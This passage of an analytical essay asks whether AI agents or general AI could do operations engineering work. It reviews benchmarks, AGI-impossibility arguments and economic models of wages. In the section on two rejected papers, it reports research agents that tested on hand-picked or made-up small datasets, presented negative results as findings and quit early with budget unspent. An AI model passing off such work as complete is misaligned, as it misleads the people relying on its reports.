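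Agents also fail at some technical work. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 can't solve some of OpenAI's research debugging problems, which experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. Debugging is close to what the shop's engineer does during an incident, so these failures are a reason to doubt that agents need only slightly more of their current abilities to do operations work.

### Two rejected papers

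Researchers usually test whether AI can do research by giving it a number to improve, such as a model's training speed. Some have instead submitted AI-written papers to conferences. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that reviewers' decisions are too erratic for an acceptance to prove much. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees assess the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the ones accepted.

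Kirgis and colleagues found two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of each paper, six days, $3,000 of model use and access to computing for experiments. The agent couldn't look up the answers because they hadn't been published. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then marked the agent's papers as if reviewing them for a conference.

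The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents started with ideas much like the authors' own. They tested these on small datasets they picked by hand or made up, got negative results, and presented those as findings.

Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards. They sent drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance and found many of the faults that the human authors later found. The agents responded by adding caveats. They finished with hours left and more than half the model budget unspent, which they could have used to improve their papers. The papers also broke the conference's rules.

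The authors knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own methods. Two papers are also a very small sample, although Kirgis and colleagues got similar results when they repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and Codex. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

The agents' mistakes would matter in many other jobs. An engineer planning the shop's capacity for Christmas also has to notice when she has too little data, abandon a method that isn't working and judge when the forecast is good enough to act on. An agent could fail at all of these even if it wrote faultless forecasting software.

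### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Researchers have tested AI far more on coding than on most other work. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2026) cites figures showing that mathematics and coding get 39.7% of benchmarking effort, while the related occupations make up 3.5% of American jobs.

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of work. It has 30 tasks for each of 44 occupations, drawn from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. Professionals in each occupation based the tasks on their own work. Other professionals compared an AI's work with a person's, without knowing which was which, and picked the better one or called a tie. In the first results, published in September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, matching or beating the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. In December 2025, OpenAI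 reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2.

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025), by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, produced very different results. It tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, including animations, architectural plans, product designs and games. Each agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. In the first results, from October 2025, the best agent succeeded at 2.5% of the projects, or about six.

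Longer projects explain only part of this gap. GDPval tasks took professionals about seven hours on average, and the median freelance project took 11.5 hours. If we treat GDPval's 47.6% as a success rate and assume that agents are equally likely to fail in each hour of human work, they should have finished about 30% of 11.5-hour projects.

The kind of work probably matters more. Many GDPval tasks end in a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides, which language models can produce with ordinary office software. Many of the freelance projects require an agent to use design software and judge how the result looks, sounds or moves. Suppose the online shop wants a report on last month's sales and an animated advertisement for its loyalty scheme. An agent might write the report as well as an analyst would, but make an advertisement the shop can't use because the loyalty card changes colour halfway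 through.

These scores are old, and today's agents may finish many more freelance projects than the best agent did in 2025. Both tests also give the agent a written brief and never require it to find out what the client wants. Even a high score would not show whether an agent could do all of an analyst's or designer's job.

GDPval also covers fewer than 5% of American occupations. To cover the rest, Wan and colleagues had a language model simulate a worker using a chatbot and estimate the time saved on each step of a task. They estimated that chatbots could save substantial time on at least half the tasks in 46.6% of occupations. These savings are simulated, and a worker who saves time on a task still has to do the rest of it.

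Workers don't seem to be using most of these opportunities. Of the tasks on which the simulation predicted substantial savings, 79.4% had little recorded use of Claude. Apart from chatbots' own limits, such as being unable to do physical work, the main obstacles were privacy and companies' computer systems. The shop's accountant, for example, may not be allowed to paste staff salaries into a chatbot, and the chatbot may have no access to the program that holds them.

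### Does success at coding predict success elsewhere?

Progress in coding is some evidence of progress in other work. Wan and colleagues compared ten models on 143 work activities, using real questions people had asked chatbots, and the models ranked similarly on most of them. A model that is better than its rivals at one activity is therefore likely to be better at others. But a ranking doesn't show whether even the best model is good enough to do the work alone. The questions were also much simpler than a freelancer's project, and an AI graded the answers.

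Coding also has advantages that much other work lacks. A program can run an agent's code and report within seconds whether it works, so developers can train models on millions of attempts. Chan and colleagues similarly expect AI research to be automated before most other work because it is mostly digital, has many clear measures of success, and takes place inside companies with detailed data on how they do it. They point out that progress in biology may depend on slower and more expensive feedback from the real world.

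Some of the shop's office work resembles coding in this respect. An agent that matches card payments to orders can check its own results by seeing whether the totals agree. Success at coding is good evidence that AI can do this, provided the shop gives it access to the accounts. It is much weaker evidence that AI can design the loyalty scheme, because the shop may not find out for a year whether the scheme brought customers back or they would have come anyway.

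## Would general AI be able to do all of it?

Agents' results in coding and office work are only indirect evidence about what a more capable AI could do in operations. A shorter argument doesn't depend on test results, because its conclusion follows from the definition of general AI.

1. Operations work consists of cognitive work and some physical work, such as replacing disks.
2. People can do all of the cognitive work in operations.
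3. General AI can, by definition, do any cognitive task that a person can do, at least as well.
4. General AI could therefore do all operations work except the physical part.

The argument is valid, so if the first three steps are true, the fourth must be too. But it doesn't show that anyone will ever build general AI. Similarly, a medicine that cured every disease would cure asthma, but that doesn't mean anyone will develop one.

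The third step also needs a strict definition. AGI as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it can fail one task in ten, and the online shop might depend on that task. Other definitions concern learning. A writer for The Hinternet, an online magazine, took AGI to mean a system that can perform any intellectual task a person can, and argued that it was impossible. After readers objected, the writer decided that AGI's defenders mean a system that could learn any such task, so it wouldn't need to know Karakalpak, a Central Asian language, in advance. Like a newly hired engineer, such a system might be unable to run the shop on its first day.

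### Murphy's perfect engineer

In theoretical computer science, an oracle is an imaginary black box that answers a question perfectly in one step. Theorists use oracles to work out what would follow if a hard problem became easy. Murphy did the same in his 2025 talk, asking reliability engineers to suppose they had a perfect SRE, or "AGI SRE". He had already asked them a similar question in *What If the Promise of AIOps Was True?*, because many of them treated AIOps as a joke.

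Murphy then gave reasons to think something like the oracle might become real. He pointed to METR's chart of time horizons and to AI's gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, achieved with fewer special accommodations than before. He also showed how much technology companies were spending on AI, and suggested that something like the oracle was a likely candidate for what money could create.

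One of Murphy's reasons was his view that nearly everyone, engineers included, thinks AI couldn't do their own job, much as most drivers rate themselves better than average. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, had suggested this about venture capitalists. Murphy concluded that each profession is probably less immune to automation than its members imagine.

This is a good reason to discount an engineer's confidence that AI can't replace her, but it doesn't show that AI can, because people in a job AI couldn't do would say the same thing. Engineers also know about tasks that outsiders overlook. People who sell automation have the opposite incentive, and Murphy himself runs a small start-up working on AI and reliability.

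Murphy listed possible limits, including compounding errors, the time engineers spend correcting AI's work, and AI's trouble with trade-offs between the short and long term. For example, an agent might restart the shop's database every night for a year instead of getting somebody to repair the checkout. He also mentioned a report that businesses were getting no return from generative AI.

These are limits of AI in 2025, and a system that still had them would not be general AI. They are therefore relevant to when general AI might arrive, but they do not weaken the argument from definition. Murphy told his audience that he thought their profession would still be needed, but added on his next slide that this applied "only for pre-AGI".

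### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Suppose the shop has a server called "test-2" which, for historical reasons, processes all refunds. The engineer knows this because refunds stopped when she once switched it off. Nobody wrote this down, so no AI could have learned it in training.

A new engineer also starts without this unwritten knowledge. She learns it by asking colleagues, watching them work and making mistakes. Unwritten knowledge is therefore an obstacle for any AI that can't learn on the job, but to count as general, an AI would have to be able to learn whatever a new engineer can.

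Today's models are poor at learning as they work. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, considers continuous learning an unsolved problem. A model doesn't automatically update its underlying knowledge when it encounters something new, and it can lose track of important information during a long task. Hassabis still expects AGI within a few years.

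Developers partly work around the problem by having agents write notes and read them later. Notes work well for facts, such as what test-2 does, but less well for skills, such as judging from a graph that something is about to go wrong. They also depend on someone supplying the knowledge. Meta's Diviner saved far more time in groups whose experts had written diagnostic procedures for it. Engineers who expect an agent to replace them have little reason to write such procedures.

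Murphy raised a related worry about deskilling, the loss of skilled labour when technology lets less skilled people do the work. He thought it had "huge implications" for AI's training data as well as for staff. If agents handle the incidents, engineers will leave fewer examples of good repairs for the next model to learn from. General AI might not need those examples, since it could learn from its own repairs. The shop could also copy what one instance had learned to all the others, whereas it loses much of what an engineer knows when she resigns.

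### Ashby's law of requisite variety

In the 1950s, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby proposed a law about control. To keep a system in a desired state, a controller needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances that require different responses.

Suppose that twelve kinds of fault can stop the shop's payments, and each needs a different repair. An engineer who knows only four repairs can deal with at most four of the faults, however cleverly she chooses between them. More generally, if any given response leads to a different outcome for each disturbance, then

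number of possible outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

The shop wants only one outcome, that customers can pay. With twelve faults and four responses, it must expect at least three different outcomes. It needs twelve responses to guarantee the one it wants.

Murphy listed Ashby's law among his reasons to believe in an AGI SRE, but he didn't explain why on his slide. The likely reason is that large systems can fail in more ways than a team can prepare for. An AI that can read every log and write new code during an incident has many more possible responses than an engineer with a folder of playbooks.

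A sceptic can also argue from the same law. Larger systems face more disturbances, some of them from outside, such as an attack or a supplier's new rules. Companies also restrict what agents may do, which leaves an agent with fewer ways to respond. An agent allowed only to restart programs and restore old versions can't replace an expired security certificate, however intelligent it is. Restrictions meant to prevent mistakes such as deleting a database could therefore also keep an agent from doing the whole job.

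The law also applies to people, so it can't show that general AI would fail where people succeed. If the shop gave the AI the same access as its engineer, the AI would have at least the same responses available. The shop could also reduce the number of disturbances, for instance by using one kind of database for every service.

### Failures nobody has seen before

Murphy's last limit was the unknown unknown, a problem nobody has thought to look for. Clark and colleagues' tests suggested that today's agents do worse on unfamiliar faults.

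People have no record of a new fault to consult either. They reason from how the system should work, test possible explanations, and can often stop the harm before they understand the cause. This is all cognitive work, so general AI could do it at least as well. If no engineer could have dealt with a fault, relying on AI would leave the organization no worse off.

Even if the AI were as good as the best engineer, relying on one model for every task would still be risky. Suppose the same model wrote the checkout code, reviewed it, and then had to find out why it failed. If the model was wrong about how the database counts connections, it might make the same mistake all three times. Several engineers would be less likely to share one misunderstanding. Having a different company's model review the code might reduce this risk.

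### Systems that AI makes more complex

AI might also make operations harder. Murphy expected it to produce many more lines of code, which would raise total risk unless each line became less risky. If the shop's code tripled, for example, faults per thousand lines would have to fall by two thirds to keep the number of faults the same. Murphy also asked whether engineers could make old details irrelevant faster than they created new ones to remember.

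An article on LeadDev, a website for engineering managers, predicts more incidents from AI-written code and fewer experts with the deep knowledge to diagnose them. It concludes that "only AI-powered tools" can keep up with the problems AI-driven development introduces. But companies could also release less code or simplify what they have. And even if people can't keep up, AI might not be able to either.

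This objection can break the argument from definition, because the second step, that people can do all of the cognitive work in operations, is true today but may not stay true. Suppose that AI agents rebuild the shop's systems over several years until no person or team could repair them. General AI only has to match people, so the definition would no longer guarantee that it could repair them either. The shop would need an AI that was better than people at this work, or a rule against releasing anything that people can't understand. An AI that is good at building such systems may well be good at repairing them, but that is a prediction about the technology and doesn't follow from the definition.

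### Disks, cables and robots

An AI could be general without being able to do physical work. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) examines how AI might develop after it reaches human level, but explicitly excludes predictions about robotics. Even the most automated accelerator on Reimann and colleagues' survey scale would need people for physical repairs.

Replacing a failed disk in a modern server is one of the easier jobs for a robot, because the racks are in fixed positions and manufacturers already make disks that people can replace while the server is running. The robot would have to travel to the right rack, find the disk, release a catch, pull the disk out and push in a new one without disturbing its neighbours. Tracing a loose cable is much harder, because the cable bends and may be hidden behind fifty others, which the robot would have to move aside without pulling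 any out. Working on a data centre's pumps, fans and backup generators takes different tools and far more strength.

A more capable AI could plan these movements better, but somebody would still have to build the robots at a price that competes with a technician's wages. In the meantime, operators can reduce the need for physical repairs by leaving a failed server in its rack and moving its work to a spare. An AI could also diagnose the fault and guide a technician through the repair, so one person with little training could look after more equipment.

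Whether general AI could do all operations work depends on whose work we count. It could do all of this work for a shop that rents its servers, but the cloud provider would still need technicians. Automating all operations work across the economy would also require robots.

### Is general AI mathematically impossible?

The philosopher Barry Smith and his co-author Jobst Landgrebe have argued since 2019 that general AI cannot exist. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2019), they reasoned that general AI would have to emulate human dialogue, which no program can do because no mathematical model of it is possible. They still expected more limited dialogue systems to be useful.

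In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (second edition, 2025), Landgrebe and Smith extend their argument from dialogue to the whole human mind. They maintain that the brain is a complex system and that no mathematical model can predict such a system. Its behaviour depends on a long history, not just the last step or two. It is also non-ergodic, which means that averages over time and space lose information needed to predict it. They believe that human-level intelligence would require a software emulation of the brain, which would in turn require a predictive mathematical model of it. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), they liken what a machine can achieve to a weather forecast, which only partly emulates the weather.

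William Rapaport, a computer scientist at the same university as Smith, replied in detail in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). He finds that Landgrebe and Smith assert that nobody could ever model complex systems, but support only the claim that we don't know how to. A real proof of impossibility derives a contradiction, as in the proof that no program can decide for every program whether it will ever stop. Landgrebe and Smith instead rely partly on physicists, including Richard Feynman, who doubted that the necessary revolution in mathematics would come.

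Rapaport also denies that AI has to emulate a brain. It could produce the same results in a different way, and it only needs to come within the range of human ability. People also act on incomplete models of the world, because a complete one would be too complicated to use.

Operations work supports Rapaport on this point. The shop's engineer had no model that could predict the whole system, but she restored the old checkout by making one reversible change and watching what happened. Landgrebe and Smith argue that an approximate model of a complex system will "deviate exponentially from reality". This is a serious problem for weather forecasters, who can't correct the weather when it departs from the forecast. An engineer can take a new measurement every few seconds and correct her mistakes before they grow. The objection is stronger for the Christmas forecast, though people also get that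 forecast wrong.

Recent language models have weakened the 2019 version of the argument. They can hold long conversations on almost any subject, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that no program can emulate human dialogue. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that true emulation requires something chatbots still lack. But then it is less clear that an AI needs true emulation to do a job.

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) respond to two defences of AI, one of which is theoretical. Mathematicians have proved that a large enough neural network can approximate any of a very wide class of functions, and some physicists believe that a universal computer could simulate any physical process. Landgrebe and Smith reject this defence, and they are right that it proves little about AI in practice. Even if a network that could do the shop's operations work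 exists in principle, people might not have the data or computing power to find it.

The other defence is that benchmark scores have risen quickly. Landgrebe and Smith reply that some benchmarks contain faulty questions, that some answers have leaked into training data, and that developers aim for high scores. But leaked answers can't explain success on problems that nobody had solved. Genewein and colleagues cite AI runs that constructed a proof about the Navier–Stokes equation and others that drafted patches for nearly a thousand vulnerabilities in the Linux operating system.

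Even so, these results don't refute Landgrebe and Smith's central claim, which is about open-ended environments. Writing a proof or a patch has a fixed goal, and a program can often check the result. Better evidence comes from agents that work on live systems, where customers and suppliers can behave unpredictably. Meta's Diviner is far from general AI, but its successes show that an AI can do useful cognitive work in a changing environment without a complete model of it.

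### A proof that learning is too hard

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues accept that a computer program could in principle reproduce human thought, but they claim to prove that nobody could create such a program by machine learning in a realistic amount of time.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data on how people behave in different situations and can use any learning method, including those not yet invented. She has to find a program, no longer than a fixed length, that satisfies

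Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here A(s) is what the program does in situation s, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours that a person might show in that situation. If a person might show two of ten possible behaviours, a random choice would be human-like 20% of the time. Dr. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed on every attempt, but a successful attempt must produce a program that beats this rate by a margin ε(n), where n is the length of the situation's description. The margin may shrink as n increases, but not too quickly.

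Van Rooij and colleagues argue that reaching even this target, which looks very easy, is intractable, meaning that the time required would grow so fast with n that no computer could keep up. Their proof uses another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance, which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already proved intractable. In that problem, someone receives data and a promise that either a small program can predict the data perfectly or no small program can do noticeably better than guessing. The task is to say which is true.

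Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. She could run it on the data from Perfect-vs-Chance and test the resulting program on fresh examples. If the program did clearly better than guessing, a perfect program must exist. Otherwise, there probably isn't one. She would have quickly solved a problem that has no quick solution, so her method can't exist.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap between the proof and its conclusion. The data in Perfect-vs-Chance can follow almost any pattern that a computer can generate quickly. Human behaviour follows particular patterns. Chess players, for example, nearly always make legal moves. The proof shows that no fast method can learn every pattern, but Dr. Ingenia's method only has to learn the human ones.

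Guerzhoy shows the problem by replacing "human behaviour" with the labels on ImageNet, a collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, yet neural networks have been doing it since 2012. The same proof would even rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

Van Rooij and colleagues say Dr. Ingenia's task is easier than a real engineer's because her data contain no errors and her target is so low. Guerzhoy replies that they also made it harder by requiring her method to work on arbitrary data, so they can't treat its difficulty as a minimum for the real task. To repair the proof, someone would have to describe human behaviour mathematically and show that it is hard to learn. They would also have to account for learning methods that suit some kinds of data especially well.

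Van Rooij and colleagues expected readers to cite impressive AI systems against them. They call such systems "decoys" and predict that rigorous tests will reveal how differently these systems behave from people. They are right that no finite set of test scores can refute a theorem about how difficulty grows. But Guerzhoy's objection doesn't depend on test scores, and it leaves the theorem with no established connection to human behaviour. Guerzhoy notes that he hasn't proved the opposite, so learning human-level intelligence could still be intractable.

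Faults in computer systems also follow patterns that both engineers and learning programs can use. For example, many faults occur soon after a change.

### Are language models the wrong design?

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks machines can reach human-level intelligence, but not through language models. In his view, a system that learns mainly by predicting text doesn't acquire a good enough model of the world to predict the consequences of its actions and to plan. He has proposed systems that would learn much of this model from video, as children learn a great deal by watching before they can read.

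*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar case. It lists six unsolved problems: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, learning from less data, generalisation and reliability. Hierarchical planning means breaking a large goal into smaller goals, and those into actions. The post claims that language models have made no progress on any of the six.

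That claim is too strong. On METR's tests, the length of task that the best models complete 80% of the time has grown from minutes to hours, which is progress in reliability, at least on tasks of that kind. Genewein and colleagues also cite the conversion of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, which would be hard to do without dividing the work into parts. The claim is more convincing for continual learning, which Hassabis also considers unsolved.

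LeCun's objection may matter less for operations than for jobs in the physical world. The shop's engineer learns about her systems largely from text and numbers, such as logs, code and measurements, which a language model can read. But she also needs to understand causes, and Clark and colleagues' agents couldn't fully explain why repeated retries kept a system overloaded. We can't tell from that failure whether agents need a new design or just more training on such faults.

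If LeCun is right, general AI won't arrive until somebody invents something better than a language model. That could delay it by years or decades, but it wouldn't affect the argument from definition, which doesn't depend on how the AI is designed.

Others expect progress to slow whatever the design. charity.wtf's *My (hypothetical) SRECon26 keynote (xpost)*, a blog post for reliability engineers, accepts that AI has radically changed software development but calls AGI "an elaborate thought experiment". It points out that technological breakthroughs typically bring enormous change early on and then level off. This is a reasonable warning against extending METR's curve indefinitely, but it doesn't establish whether AI would level off above or below the ability needed to run the shop.

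### Before general AI, or only with it?

Operations work could be automated without general AI if a more specialised system learned to do it. Even if AI's abilities plateaued for a long time, a great deal of work might still be automated because the same abilities would become cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task will fall by at least a factor of four a year if recent trends continue. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. They call this "cognitive industrialization", in which the work today's AI can do becomes a cheap commodity.

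Genewein and colleagues work at Google DeepMind, which has a stake in this prediction, but they also explain how it could fail. The most useful AI might need ever larger models, or companies might use the extra computing power for research. Attackers and defenders in computer security might each use more computing power to outdo the other. Cheap computing also can't provide an ability that no model has, and extra reasoning barely helped the agents in Fu and colleagues' repair tests.

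Genewein and colleagues expect that many cognitive tasks may still require people, and that companies would be under pressure to automate these bottlenecks. In operations, these tasks might be rare but very varied. One month a shop's payments might fail because a contract with a supplier had lapsed, and the next because of a new law on storing customers' data. Computer scientists call a problem "AI-complete" if solving it would require general AI. An operations engineer's job might be AI-complete if she has to be ready for anything, even though most of her daily work doesn't require general AI.

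But she doesn't have to do everything herself, and when a contract lapses, she calls the shop's lawyer. An AI in her place would need to recognise that the problem was legal and ask the right person, which takes much less knowledge than drafting the new contract. General AI would have to be able to do the lawyer's job too. So AI could probably do the cognitive work of operations somewhat before it could do all cognitive work. It would probably handle familiar incidents first and decisions such as the loyalty scheme near the end.

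General AI in the strict sense would be able to do every cognitive task in operations that people can still do themselves. A forecast date for general AI is therefore the latest date by which machines could do the cognitive part of operations, though they could do it years earlier. This limit doesn't apply to physical work, such as replacing disks.

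## If AI could do all the work, would people still do some of it?

An employer with an AI that could do every task in operations might still pay people to do some of them. Whether it would depends on costs, laws and trust. Economists who have modelled an economy with general AI mostly agree that people could go on working. They disagree about wages, largely because they make different assumptions about the last tasks that machines learn to do.

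### A wage capped by the cost of computing

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, models an economy in which AI can do every kind of work, including physical work done by controlling machines, if it gets enough compute (computing power). Restrepo is an economist at Yale who also sits on an advisory council at Anthropic. He assumes that the world's supply of compute will keep growing without limit, and that for each task some fixed amount of compute, α, can replace an hour of a person's time. The amount of a task that gets done is then

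human hours + compute used ÷ α

Restrepo divides all work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is work the economy needs more of to keep growing. If the amount stayed fixed while everything else expanded, its price would rise without limit. His examples include producing energy, delivering goods and maintaining the economy's infrastructure, which would presumably include its computer systems. The other kind is supplementary work, which he called accessory work in an earlier draft. The economy can keep growing without more of it. Examples might be crafts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics.

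In the long run, AI does every kind of bottleneck work. Suppose it did everything in the economy except repair failed checkouts. As compute grew, there would be more shops but the same number of engineers, so the price of an hour's repair work would climb. Once it exceeded the cost of the compute needed for the same repair, somebody would switch to AI. Supplementary work may never become expensive enough to prompt that switch.

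Once AI does some of every kind of bottleneck work, people and compute no longer depend on each other. Before then, output might be proportional to √(compute × labour), in which case halving the number of workers would cut output by 29%, however much compute there was. Afterwards, leaving aside supplementary work that only people do, output is

A × (compute + the compute that people's work saves)

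where A is the output from one unit of compute. Suppose the economy has a million units of compute and a hundred engineers who save five units each. Halving the number of engineers would now cut output by only 0.025%.

The cost of compute also limits wages. If AI can do an hour of incident work for $20 of compute, no employer will pay a person more than $20 to do it. An engineer who could also negotiate contracts, which would take $50 of compute an hour, would do that instead and earn up to $50. People doing supplementary work that AI doesn't do earn less than the compute would cost, since otherwise employers would automate it.

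For the online shop's night rota, the limit works out to less than $20 for each hour on call. An engineer has to be available all night even if nothing breaks, but an AI uses much of its compute only when there is an incident. With four one-hour incidents a month, the repairs would cost $80 in compute, so the shop would pay an engineer no more than $80 a month to be on call for them, which few people would accept.

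In Restrepo's model, wages stay above zero because compute always has another valuable use, so a person whose work saves compute is worth paying. He assumes that the compute needed for each task eventually stops falling. Until then, the limit on wages may fall quickly. If the cost of a fixed AI task fell by a factor of four each year, as Genewein and colleagues project from recent trends, the $20 limit would fall to $1.25 after two years.

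Restrepo argues that total wages would still be at least as high as before AGI, because a group of workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. They would be better off staying in the AI economy if they earned more there. This argument applies to workers as a group, so a particular engineer could still lose most of her pay. It also fails if the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for land or energy.

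Labour's share of income falls towards zero because people's contribution stays fixed while compute keeps growing. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers can perform about 10^21 operations a second and a human brain between 10^16 and 10^18. By those figures, all those computers match only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. If someone invented AGI tomorrow, there might be too little compute to replace many people at first. He considers 10^54 operations a second possible in the long run, which would make the contribution of eight billion brains negligible.

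How abruptly wages change depends on whether compute or algorithms limit automation. If compute is scarce, employers automate gradually and total wages rise throughout. If compute is plentiful but algorithms are the limit, an engineer's pay could drop suddenly when a new model can do the last task that only she could do.

### Wages that collapse before full automation

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, use similar economics but expect wages to collapse in some cases. They rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them, and assume machines can do ever more demanding tasks over time.

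Automating a task affects wages in two ways. It makes production cheaper, which raises demand for the tasks that only people can do, but it also pushes the displaced workers into those remaining tasks. Investment in new machines helps workers, because the machines are more useful with people doing the rest of the work. Wages therefore depend on a race between automation and investment. Workers are scarce only as long as

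share of tasks automated < capital ÷ (capital + labour)

One of Korinek and Suh's examples has ten times as much capital as labour. Wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks, and soon afterwards fall by about 85%, even though only people can do the remaining tasks.

They simulate four scenarios:

| Scenario | Tasks that machines can do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, but never all | Rise with output, which grows by about 2% a year |
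| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but never all | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

The scenarios differ mainly in whether human tasks have a maximum difficulty. If they do, perhaps because the brain can only do a finite amount of computing, machines eventually reach it. If they don't, people always have something left to do, but not necessarily for good wages. With the values Korinek and Suh chose, wages would collapse if machines learned more than 18% of the remaining tasks every year, because investment could not keep up with automation.

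Korinek and Suh's wage collapse and Restrepo's claim that total wages won't fall below their level before AGI can both be right, because the two models use different baselines. Restrepo compares AGI with an economy that has no compute, while Korinek and Suh start with one in which machines already make workers more productive. Their starting values imply a wage of about 1.4 units, which falls to 0.5 under full automation, the same wage a worker would earn with no machines. People used to today's wages could therefore lose almost two thirds of their pay even if Restrepo's claim holds.

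Korinek and Suh find that wages can start growing again after the collapse if AI also speeds up research, because better technology makes even replaceable workers more productive. But if some essential mineral is in fixed supply, wages eventually fall to the return on capital, even if people always have tasks that machines can't do.

### The slowest task

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) expect much slower change because of what they call weak links. When every task is essential, the task that gets done least limits total output. Suppose the shop's agents can write 500 good changes a day, but its bank requires the engineer to approve each one and she can check only 20. The shop will release 20 changes a day even if it doubles the number of agents, so her time becomes very valuable.

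Jones and Tonetti calculate how much the economy would gain if machines could do some tasks infinitely well and nothing else changed. If s is the share of GDP that now pays for those tasks, output is multiplied by

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is zero, it can't at all, and when σ is one, the formula gives an infinite gain from doing a task infinitely well. Software is about 2% of GDP, so with σ at 0.5, infinitely good software would raise output by only about 2%. If all cognitive work is a third of GDP and σ is 0.3, the value they prefer, doing all of that work infinitely well would raise output by less than a fifth. With σ at 0.75, output would more than triple.

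These calculations show how much depends on σ, but they understate the likely gain because people freed from cognitive work could move to other tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's full simulations, automation spreads and speeds up research. If automation continues at its historical pace across American business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. No real economy can have infinite income, so this result is better read as a sign that the model stops applying.

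The paper is marked as preliminary, and its history of automation is partly based on asking ChatGPT which tasks machines took over in which year. Others expect the weak links to disappear sooner. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks economists forecast less growth than AI researchers largely because they take bottlenecks more seriously.

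Restrepo also takes bottlenecks seriously, but assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every bottleneck task. Jones and Tonetti also consider a case in which 5% of tasks always need people, such as running a kindergarten classroom or rewiring an old building. With σ at 0.3, automating the other 95% infinitely well would multiply output by about 3.6, after which the economy could grow only as fast as people got better at the remaining tasks. The people who do those tasks would earn well because they would be scarce. Few of the tasks would be in operations, where general AI could, by definition, do all the cognitive work.

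### Will new tasks keep appearing?

Technology has often created new jobs while automating old ones. For example, nobody was a site reliability engineer before 2003. If this continued, people might always have new work to move into, but none of these three models relies on that happening.

Korinek and Suh argue that new jobs combine old tasks in new ways. For example, prompt engineering, or writing instructions for AI, involves deciding what one wants, writing a request, reading the answer and judging whether to try again. People could do all of these things long before chatbots existed. If machines can do each of the basic tasks, they can also do new combinations.

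Jones and Tonetti treat inventions as new ways of doing tasks that have always existed. Farmers have always tilled soil, first by hand, then with an ox and now with a GPS-guided tractor. They also point out that if every task is essential, adding new ones could reduce output, since each is another possible weak link.

New tasks would protect wages only if people could do them and AI couldn't. This is plausible with today's AI because a new task may depend on knowledge that no model has learned. General AI could do any new cognitive task that people could, so it would compete for the work as soon as it appeared. People might keep an advantage for a while if they learned a new task first, but an AI that learned it could copy the skill to every workplace at once.

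### Jobs that people keep for other reasons

Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that society reserves for people even though machines could do it. Their examples are priests, judges and lawmakers. The compute cost of a machine doesn't limit wages in these jobs, because employers can't use a machine instead. Korinek and Suh find that with enough of these jobs, wages could keep growing after full automation became possible.

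Some operations jobs could survive because the law requires someone to be responsible. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will require that people be able to oversee, override and stop high-risk AI systems once its rules for those systems apply. These systems include AI that serves as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure or the supply of water, gas or electricity, and AI that assesses people's creditworthiness. An agent that only restored the shop's old checkout would probably not count as high-risk. Even for high-risk systems, the Act generally doesn't require a person to approve every action.

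Financial law also assigns responsibility to people. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, makes a bank's management body ultimately responsible for the bank's technology risks. In the United States, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act requires the chief executive and finance chief of a listed company to certify its financial reports personally. Neither law requires a person to repair a failed database, so a bank could let AI do nearly all its operations work as long as its managers remained responsible for the result.

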